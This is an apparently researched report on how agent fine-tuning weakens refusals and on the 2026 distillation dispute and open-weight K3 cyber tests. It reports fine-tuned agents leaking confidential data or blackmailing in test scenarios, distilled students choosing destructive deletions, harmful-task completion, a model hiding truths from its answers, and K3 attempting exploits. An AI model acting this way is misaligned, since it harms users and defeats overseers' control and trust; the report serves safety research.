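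For those two models, the extra harm on the web came from greater skill. Llama's came from both greater skill and fewer refusals. It completed 24 more harmful web tasks after training, while its refusals fell by 15 and its failures by nine. The two causes need different fixes. A developer can try to restore refusals that a model has lost. But if the model already attempted harmful tasks and failed only for lack of skill, any training that makes it a good agent will raise its harmful completion rate unless the developer also teaches it to refuse things it never refused before.

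Llama's coding results are harder to explain by skill, because its score on useful tasks didn't change. That score is a little doubtful, though, because the paper elsewhere gives different figures for the fine-tuned Llama agent, with 84.3% on the same useful tasks and 76.2% of the harmful web tasks completed. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the main result, but differences of a few points between models shouldn't be given much weight.

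### The opening words of an answer

Each part of a language model's answer depends on what it has already written, so the first few words strongly influence the rest. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals on the harmful code tasks began with "I can't". Agent trajectories begin with the agent starting its task. After training on them, Llama gave high probability to such openings even when the request was harmful, and once it had started a task it usually continued.

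The researchers tested this explanation by forcing every answer from the fine-tuned Llama to start with "I can't". The model then refused all the harmful web tasks, but it also refused many useful ones. Its success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on useful web tasks and from 84.3% to 46.8% on household chores. The forced opening worked much less well for code, where Llama still completed 48.1% of the harmful tasks, compared with 63.4% without it.

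The researchers then searched for a better opening by having a second model, such as GPT-4o, propose five candidates in each of 20 rounds. They scored each candidate by how many harmful tasks the agent refused and how many useful tasks it completed, and used the best ones as examples in later rounds. The highest-scoring openings raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on code tasks, and lowered success on useful tasks by only 1.8 points on average. Even so, Llama refused only 35.6% of the harmful code tasks. Adding a separate model to screen requests raised this to 39.1%.

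Measurements inside the fine-tuned models suggest why a few words can have such a large effect. The models' internal states still responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". When the researchers strengthened the internal signal associated with harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate on the web tasks rose from zero to 95.9%. Fine-tuning had apparently left the model able to detect harmful requests but less likely to refuse them.

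Whoever runs the agent has to add the opening, so it is most useful to a company that hosts its own agent and wants to avoid trouble with customers' requests.

### Deleting the harmful steps

A publisher who finds harmful actions in a set of trajectories will probably want to delete those actions and keep the rest. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the KAIST study. Dixit made separate versions of the model by fine-tuning it on four datasets, each with about 1,000 trajectories or a similar amount of text:

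- **Adversarial:** Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote trajectories in which an agent does an ordinary job but gets past an obstacle by illegitimate means. In one, an agent analysing students' work lowers the priority of a campus printer-monitoring program that is using the processor.
- **Filtered:** These are the adversarial trajectories after Gemini deleted the offending steps and any mention of their results.
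- **Harmless from the start:** Gemini wrote these without any instruction to include a conflict.
- **ToolACE:** This is a public tool-use dataset from another source.

Dixit also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a second version of the harmless set from the same tasks and instructions. Dixit then ran each fine-tuned model through Anthropic's tests, which put an agent in a fictional situation where it could leak confidential information or blackmail someone. Each test was run 1,000 times per model.

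| Training data | Leaked information | Blackmailed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| Harmless, written by Claude | 11.0% | 0.3% or less |
| Harmless, written by Gemini | 15.5% | 0.3% or less |
| Filtered | 24.6% | 2.6% |
| Adversarial | 24.9% | 1.7% |

Training on the adversarial set made leaking about five times as common, and deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference. Blackmail was too rare to say much about. None of the models schemed against their developers in further tests, so the harmful effect of the training seems limited to particular situations.

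Dixit thinks the instruction to write about a conflict influenced the whole trajectory, including the choice of tools and the order of the steps. He also thinks the filter removed only the part a reader would notice. The tool names in the data looked ordinary. Dixit couldn't tell whether the wording or the structure caused the effect, and suggests replacing the tool names with random synonyms to find out.

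Gemini's instructions for filtering the data were also to remove the agent's checks on its own permissions along with the sabotage, though a careful agent ought to make such checks. This could have taught the model to be less careful. It probably doesn't explain the gap between the filtered set and the set that was harmless from the start, since the instructions for the harmless set didn't ask for permission checks either.

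I would be more confident in the exact ranking if Dixit had trained several models on each dataset. The error margins come from repeating one prompt with one fine-tuned model, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

In a related experiment, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found that repeating the training can change a great deal. They trained a teacher model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer deleting things. They then recorded 400 of its trajectories on safe tasks, such as listing files, and removed every trajectory that mentioned deletion or anything like it. They trained a student model on the rest and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the rules, where it could either delete the account or suspend it.

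The student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the original model, but the rate varied widely across the three training runs (8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%). When another language model inspected the filtered data, it removed one trajectory out of 1,200, and the students trained on the rest were no safer.

Some of the effect came from fine-tuning in general. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks also chose destructive actions 16.4% of the time, because it had learned to commit to an action at once. When the agents could look around before acting, that student behaved almost like the original model, which destroyed something in 6.4% of its attempts. The student of the deletion-prone teacher still did so in 33.9%. The students nearly always obeyed instructions that forbade deletion.

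Dang and colleagues could not identify what passed the habit to the student. They suspect that the filter may have contributed, since it discarded between 39% and 84% of the trajectories and so changed which tasks the student trained on. For larger models, though, the filter kept most of the data and the student still picked up the habit.

They built their teacher to be destructive, and few labs would knowingly use one like it. The much smaller difference between Gemini and Claude in Dixit's harmless data is a better guide to what might happen by accident. Deliberate tampering is a separate danger. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmless-looking data designed to weaken refusals can weaken them far more than ordinary harmless data does.

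### Reinforcement learning for search

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether environments, which don't supply answers to imitate, do less damage to refusals. It used Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models practised answering factual questions with a search tool and earned a reward for a correct answer in the right format.

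After the training, the Qwen model refused harmful requests about as often as before, and it often turned them into harmless searches. For example, it turned a request for help with money laundering into a search for the legal consequences. But when the researchers used a simple prompt that made the model search before it could refuse, the trained model made a series of harmful searches, while the original model tended to make a safe search and stop. An AI judge gave the trained models' searches safety scores up to 69.6% lower than the original models'.

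The proposed cause is the reward, which encourages the model to repeat the user's request in its query because a search that closely matches the question is usually the best way to find the answer. Users want this from a search agent unless the request is harmful. As training went on, the models answered more questions correctly and their searches under the test prompt became less safe.

The remedy changes the reward. Before training, the researchers compare the original model's internal states at the start of harmful and harmless searches, and find the direction in which they differ. During training, the model then receives

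reward = task reward − λ × p

where p measures how far its internal state points in the harmful direction, and is zero if it points the other way. The constant λ sets how heavily this counts. With the penalty, the Qwen and Llama models the team tested were about as safe as the originals, and they answered ordinary questions nearly as well as without it. The calculation added 0.3% to the computing needed for each training step.

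The method needs no harmful examples because roughly a tenth of the ordinary searches already lean slightly in the harmful direction, and the penalty can correct those. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. When the team trained Qwen only on harmful requests, with the penalty but no reward for answering questions, the model stopped searching properly.

This result is promising, but Yang and colleagues tested the repaired models against the same kind of prompt that had revealed the problem, and an attacker would try other kinds. They also studied only search, and the penalty helps only if the model's developer adds it during training.

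### Agent data or any narrow training?

Other kinds of fine-tuning data can also weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, though less so than after training on harmful material. In Dixit's experiment, all the fine-tuned models, including the one trained on ToolACE, did worse on broad safety tests by similar amounts. If a lab's model refuses less often after training on the lab's trajectories, the drop could therefore be a side effect of almost any fine-tuning.

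Harmless agent data also doesn't always reduce refusals. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B on harmless tool-use data and tested it on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks and harmless counterparts. The refusal rate barely changed, from 28.4% to 27.8%. The model's score for carrying out tasks fell from 57.5% to 45.6% on the harmful tasks and from 83.6% to 63.2% on the harmless ones. As with Qwen on the web tasks, the amount of harm changed with the agent's skill and had little to do with refusals.

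There is also evidence that safety training can last. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected later training for helpfulness to undo it but found that most of it survived. Plaut tested four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on simulated tasks in which the request is usually legitimate but a careless agent could do damage, such as deleting important files when asked to free up disk space. The original models did badly, mostly because they acted before gathering enough information.

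Plaut first trained them to prefer safe trajectories and then to prefer helpful ones. To measure what remained, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

share of safety kept = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

In the experiment, training for helpfulness and safety in sequence achieved, on average, 84% of the safety-score gain that safety training alone had over helpfulness training alone. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1 and safety training alone gave 2, training for both in sequence would give 1.84.

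This doesn't contradict the KAIST study, which measured something else. Plaut measured how careless models were with mostly legitimate requests, and the training method discouraged each model from moving far from its previous version. Ordinary imitation of trajectories has no such constraint unless the developer adds one. The result suggests that safety training on agent tasks can be more durable than the refusals a model learned as a chatbot. But the safer models were consistently less helpful, even when Plaut trained them for both safety and helpfulness at once.

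Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and many date from 2024. The tests use simulated tools or invented situations, and language models often grade the results. None of the experiments used the NVIDIA, Microsoft or OpenThoughts-Agent data, so they don't measure how much those datasets weaken a model's safety. Large labs mix safety examples into their own agent training, so their finished models may not show the same losses. The findings apply most directly to a small developer who downloads a finished model, trains it only on successful trajectories, and deploys it.

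### What a lab could do before publishing data

Adding examples of refusal to the training data is the best-supported way to make a model safer. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on a mix of harmless trajectories and refusals of harmful agent tasks. Refusal rates on AgentHarm rose from 0% to 79.5% in Ministral-8B, from 21.6% to 85.8% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 52.8% to 88.6% in Functionary-Small, an agent model based on Llama. Without the harmful requests and their refusals in the training data, Qwen lost most of the improvement.

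After training, Ministral wrongly refused 2.8% of harmless requests, Qwen 5.7% and Functionary 12.5%. Qwen and Functionary still did better on harmless tasks overall than before training, while Ministral did somewhat worse. The balance between the two kinds of training example matters. Without the harmless requests, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%.

Agents often need to work around a hazard rather than refuse the task, for example by avoiding a fake login page and finishing a hotel booking. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, built a dataset for agents that operate a computer, with ordinary trajectories, refusals, and trajectories in which the agent avoids a hazard and carries on. Training for skill alone made their agent better at its work but did not teach it to avoid attacks reliably. When trained on all three kinds of trajectory, it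 avoided 66.3% of attacks in one benchmark. Most of that gain came from the refusals, while the examples of carrying on safely helped the agent stay useful.

The improvement also persisted through later training. After reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, the agent's success on OSWorld rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, and it still avoided 64.3% of attacks. More than a third of the attacks succeeded, and an attack also counts as avoided if the agent gets stuck. But the result matters for published data because downstream developers will often do this kind of training next.

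Adding safety examples to training data can make a model worse at harmless tasks, and a publisher who checks only one benchmark can miss the decline. In the *AgentDoG 1.5* experiment, adding 28,705 filtered safety trajectories raised refusals on AgentHarm to 75% and restored the model's score on the harmless versions of those tasks. But on a different benchmark of changing tool-use tasks, its success rate without any attack fell to 6.1%, compared with 25% after training on harmless data alone and 49.4% before any fine-tuning.

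Many developers will train on whatever the default download contains, so it makes sense to include the refusals in it instead of in a separate safety file.

The second precaution is to train a model on the data and test it before release. Models trained on the adversarial data and on ToolACE scored almost the same on Dixit's broad safety benchmarks but clearly differed on the leaking test. The test therefore has to make the model act as an agent, and it should include ambiguous tasks as well as plainly harmful ones. A lab should also train a comparison model on unrelated harmless data to see how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. It should repeat the training several times, because the results of Dang's three runs were far apart. Recording successes, refusals and failures separately would show whether the data had made the model more willing to do harm or only more able.

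Testing a small model need not be expensive. Dang and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 24 chip-hours, or less than $50 at $2 an hour. Testing a large model would cost much more, and a good result with a small model wouldn't guarantee one with a large model. Still, a cheap test could catch a serious problem before thousands of people download the data.

Labs could also document the teacher model, as NVIDIA does for many of its datasets. With the same tasks, the student's leak rate was 15.5% after training on Gemini's harmless trajectories and 11% after training on Claude's. The instructions to the teacher may matter more. With Gemini as the teacher each time, the leak rate rose from 15.5% to 24.9% when the instructions called for a conflict, and filtering the finished trajectories hid the reason for the increase. A useful record would therefore include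 the teacher's name, the prompts and the filtering rules.

No experiment has tested whether records of where trajectories came from lead developers to make safer agents. The records are most clearly useful when a teacher model turns out to behave dangerously, because developers can use them to find the affected models and test them again.

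## Anthropic's distillation accusations against Chinese labs

A lab can test and document the agent data it publishes, but not the data its customers collect from a hosted model. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale to train their own models. The US government later repeated the accusation and added three more companies, but China's government rejects it.

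### How a hosted agent produces training data

When a developer builds an agent on a hosted model, the model's commands and the tools' outputs usually pass through the developer's own scaffold. If the developer saves them, they form a trajectory much like the ones NVIDIA publishes, and any number of models can train on it. In *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, a former Alibaba engineer said the appeal is that a team pays for an expensive answer once and reuses it repeatedly.

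Chinese researchers have described such projects openly. In November 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. In a 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents, and these plans helped them train a smaller model to organise such teams.

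A hosted model can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Some work, such as writing a market report, can't be scored with a set of tests, so the developer can send the student model's attempts to a stronger model with a list of criteria and use its marks as the reward.

The third use is to have the hosted model invent practice tasks, such as thousands of small programs with different bugs. These tasks may be more useful than solutions. He and colleagues found that new environments and tasks improved an agent faster than extra attempts at the same tasks.

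### What Anthropic reported in February

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to the three labs more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it wrote that the labs got around this through resellers and networks of false accounts. It described all three uses of a hosted model: collecting answers, having Claude grade work, and generating tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

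| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic linked the traffic to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against set criteria, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Coordinated accounts, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
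| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration (coordinating many steps or agents) | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't define an exchange. If it means one turn of an agent's work, and a task takes 20 to 60 turns as in NVIDIA's trajectories, MiniMax could have collected between about 217,000 and 650,000 trajectories. OpenThoughts-Agent nearly doubled a model's average score with 100,000 trajectories, so a collection as large as MiniMax's might be could substantially improve an agent.

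Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax thought a better teacher model was worth the effort of switching, but we can't infer from it how much MiniMax's own model improved.

Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It has good reasons not to publish them, since they could expose other customers' data and help distillers avoid detection. Other companies have reported similar activity. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs, and Google had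 documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Both companies share Anthropic's commercial interest, but they based their reports on their own traffic.

Anthropic has a considerable interest in these accusations, because all three Chinese labs develop models that compete with Claude. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and used its post to defend them. It argued that people had mistaken the labs' progress for proof that the limits don't work, when much of that progress came from American models. It also argued that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips. The first argument depends on how much distillation contributed to the labs' progress. The second is a less convincing defence of the limits, because a lab that gets some of its models' skills from a rival's answers needs fewer chips than if it developed them all itself.

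Many people also found the complaint hypocritical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, points to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books for training. That is a fair criticism of the company's position on other people's work, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

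### The White House, the agencies and China's reply

The US government made its first broad accusation in an April memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Kratsios described an internal Moonshot platform built for the purpose, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions a day earlier. Moonshot had not publicly responded. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to use them.

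Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, just over five weeks later. Fable was unavailable for part of that time. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* reports that Anthropic switched it off for all customers on June 12 to comply with a US export order. Fable therefore can't have been the source of most of what K3 learned, because a 2.8-trillion-parameter model takes far longer than five weeks to build. But a few weeks would be enough for a lab to add new examples late in training. Older Claude models could also have contributed more than Fable did.

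Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had distilled GPT.

On July 27, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It cited the short interval between the two countries' releases and complained of a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too. At least one does, since NVIDIA lists DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models among Nemotron's teachers. But the developers of those models had published the weights, while Anthropic forbids the use it accuses the Chinese labs of making. The two sides disagree mostly about permission, since both accept the technique.

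On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly used, including Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

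The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, a weaker charge than saying it ordered them. They also relied partly on what companies had already disclosed. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions the networks of false accounts and MiniMax's 24-hour switch, both of which Anthropic had reported in February. The advisory adds companies and model names to Anthropic's account, but it is not a fully independent confirmation of it.

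The agencies linked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to teacher models including GPT-5 and Grok 4. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out months after the first versions of R1 and V3, so they could have helped only with later updates. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That may be right, but the campaign they describe began in late 2024, shortly before the first V3 appeared.

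The Reuters investigation, published in November, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. They show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but they do not show it instructing companies to distil American models. Reuters also reported that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

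### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China* reports a similar warning from Kratsios. A distilled model learns from Claude's answers, so it can't learn safeguards that are separate from those answers, such as the classifiers that screen requests to Claude and the staff who close suspicious accounts.

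A student model could learn to imitate the refusals that appear in the answers, but a lab that wants coding data has little reason to send harmful requests and would probably discard any refusals it received. The KAIST experiments showed that ordinary agent training can raise a model's harmful completion rate when the data contains no refusals.

A model trained on a safer model's outputs may still pick up some of its safe behavior. In Dixit's experiment, a model trained on Claude's harmless trajectories leaked confidential information less often than one trained on Gemini's, but more often than the original model.

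There is less evidence about the accused labs' models. The British and American government AI institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This is consistent with Anthropic's warning, but also with Moonshot having done little safety training of its own. Telling the two explanations apart would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers. Just Security, which supports sanctions, describes the extracted capabilities as stripped of their safety constraints, but says only that the research suggests distillation can weaken safety training.

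The warning is right that Claude's protections don't automatically pass to a model distilled from it, but that model's developer can still add its own. If the developer then publishes the weights, users can remove those protections too, whatever data the model was trained on.

### How much progress does distillation explain?

The American agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

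The quantities are small compared with a large model's full training data. Ten billion tokens, for example, would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that NVIDIA lists for Nemotron. No developer could build a strong model from that many tokens alone. The 150,000 exchanges also could not account for most of DeepSeek's ability, though the agencies allege much wider collection than Anthropic saw.

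But the volume of agent data is a poor measure of its value, as the OpenThoughts-Agent results show. The Chinese labs' models already had broad knowledge, and Anthropic found that the labs' requests concentrated on the skills that general training teaches least well. Distillation could therefore explain a substantial part of the labs' progress with agents, even if it explains little of their models' general knowledge.

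Without Claude, the labs could have collected trajectories from their own models or from open ones, including one another's. OpenThoughts-Agent compared teachers for a small model and found that GLM-4.7, an open model from Z.AI, was a much better teacher than OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.3-Codex. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a model of K3's size, but the result suggests that losing access to American models would slow these labs rather than stop them.

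Observers disagree about how much K3 owes to distillation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "somewhat distilled" and estimates that it is about six months behind the best closed models. Both could be right, since a lab can copy some skills and develop others. The public evidence supports the claim that distillation helped, probably most with agentic skills, but does not establish that it was the main reason for the labs' progress. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign contributed.

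### Is copied skill shallower?

In April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Part of the argument is that a company that depends on distillation will have trouble keeping up if American labs get better at detecting it. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University also warned in their 2024 paper that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

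A model that imitates good answers may learn their form better than the method behind them, and then fail on unfamiliar problems. Mowshowitz suspects that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, which fits this explanation. But training heavily on tasks that resemble benchmarks can produce the same gap without copying another model.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why K3 does well at general programming but trails American models badly at turning software flaws into working attacks. Claude's classifiers block advanced requests of that kind, so its public answers would contain few examples to learn from. This is plausible, but K3 could also be behind because such attacks are hard and it is a weaker model. If the explanation is correct, Anthropic's safeguards limited what others could copy, which would be a considerable point in the safeguards' favour.

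The idea that copied skill must be shallow has the least support of the claims about distilled models. In experiments with open data, the OpenThoughts-Agent model improved in fields its training data didn't cover, and Microsoft's small browser agent far surpassed the model it had first imitated. Anthropic itself says the Chinese labs were collecting rewards and practice tasks as well as answers. A model that trains on those has to find its own solutions, so its skill need not be any shallower than its teacher's.

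### Detecting distillation

A single request meant to collect training data can look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as many honest customers might. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns, and it shares technical clues with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. The advisory recommends similar monitoring, and CyberInsider lists some of the signs, such as automated activity around the clock and new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits.

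A company that runs agents overnight or a university testing a model on a large benchmark could match that description. Even a good detector can flag mostly honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be honest. Looking at groups of accounts together should reduce these errors, but a lab would still need to investigate before closing an account.

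Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often exploited those routes. Honest applicants such as students and small research groups may have fewer documents to prove their identity than established companies do.

### Giving suspects worse answers

A lab can give a suspected distiller worse answers instead of closing the account. At its June launch, when Fable 5 detected a distillation attempt, it passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

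When users asked for help developing advanced language models, Anthropic limited Fable's effectiveness without telling them. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* quotes the relevant passage from the model's long safety document, in which Anthropic noted that its terms already prohibited developing competing models. The limits covered work such as building pretraining systems and designing AI chips. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

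Because the limits were secret, they caused problems for many more people than that. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the limits. Users also couldn't report mistakes, since they wouldn't know when one had happened. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, observes that the fiercest criticism of restrictions meant for Chinese labs came from Western researchers.

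Within two days, Anthropic apologised, made the limits visible and promised to give a reason for each refusal through its API (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It kept the limits, citing its terms and national security. One commenter on the LessWrong post was later moved to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published paper, and said they would have missed the switch without the notice.

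In September, the US agencies nonetheless advised labs to consider secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, for example with less reasoning. They advised secrecy because a distiller who notices the change can look for a way around it. They also advised labs to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. But a lab has to recognise those people first, and a detector may flag them because their requests are unusual and repetitive. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would pay for poor answers without knowing why, and an evaluator could publish results that understate what the model can do.

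### Hidden reasoning

A student model learns more from a trajectory that includes the agent's reasoning. In the invented pricing task, a student given only the actions would see that the agent ran the tests, opened a file and changed a line, but not how the agent worked out that the code was treating a percentage as money, or why an older test had missed the mistake.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says these models never return their raw reasoning. Customers get an empty field by default but can request a summary. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning, which may be one reason the OpenThoughts-Agent team's model learned so poorly from GPT-5.3-Codex.

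Hiding Claude's reasoning only partly protects against distillation. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. An explanation written afterwards may differ from how the model reached the answer, but it can still be useful for training. Hiding the reasoning also does little against a lab that only wants Claude to grade work or write practice tasks.

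Researchers who study agents lose more when a model's reasoning is hidden. When Meta tested Code World Model for honesty, the model often stated the truth in its reasoning and left it out of the answer. An outside researcher who sees only a summary of a hosted model's reasoning could miss this if the summary omitted the revealing passage. A business trying to find out why its agent deleted the wrong file has the same problem. Anthropic could show the full reasoning to approved researchers, but it would then choose who gets to examine its model closely.

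### Terms against training competitors

Contracts are the oldest of these defences. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted in the LessWrong post, similarly prohibit using the service to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, the clause could cover a student who asks Claude to help retrain a small open model for a course.

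Distillation isn't illegal in itself, so a lab that objects to it must rely on these terms or on a less certain legal claim. Just Security doubts that trade secret law clearly covers a model's outputs, and expects criminal charges against people in China to be hard to enforce. It therefore proposes that the US government start with export restrictions on the companies and add financial sanctions if they continue. It acknowledges that this could disrupt businesses that use Chinese models and provoke China to restrict exports of critical minerals.

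Permission can also make distillation legitimate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation and warns against discouraging authorised use. Labs could help by stating plainly which academic uses they allow. Currently, a university group that obeys a broad ban has to find another teacher model for its agent, while a company that ignores the ban risks little more than losing its accounts unless a government intervenes.

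## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: open-weight agents near the frontier

A lab that suspects distillation can close accounts or change its service. Moonshot and Z.ai gave up that kind of control over their strongest agents in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27 and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 about a month later. Government institutes tested both models for hacking ability and found them only months behind the best American models. AI-assisted attacks then rose in the autumn, which provides some evidence of what follows such releases.

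### Moonshot releases K3 on schedule

Moonshot offered K3 only as a hosted service from July 16 and promised to release the weights on July 27. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the page that announced the download, listed tool calling, browsing and multi-step planning among the model's features but did not mention safety tests. Lawfare reports that Moonshot conceded K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

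Outsiders had 11 days between the two releases to test K3 while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. On July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published joint results. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or from attacking a simulated network. Moonshot released the weights four days later, as planned. A hosted trial adds to safety only if a bad result could delay the release of the weights. But the institutes also found K3 well behind the best American models, so Moonshot could have read the report as reassuring.

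Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so very few people can run it on their own machines. Most have to rent it from a hosting company. Under the licence's main restriction, a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The licence also requires the largest products to display the model's branding. Neither condition applies to internal use, which TechInformed describes as use that gives outsiders no access to the model, its outputs or its abilities. This exemption would arguably cover a criminal group running K3 on its own servers.

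### The joint test of K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One, ExploitBench, gives an agent 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The lowest steps include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But K3 did not achieve code execution on any task, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20.

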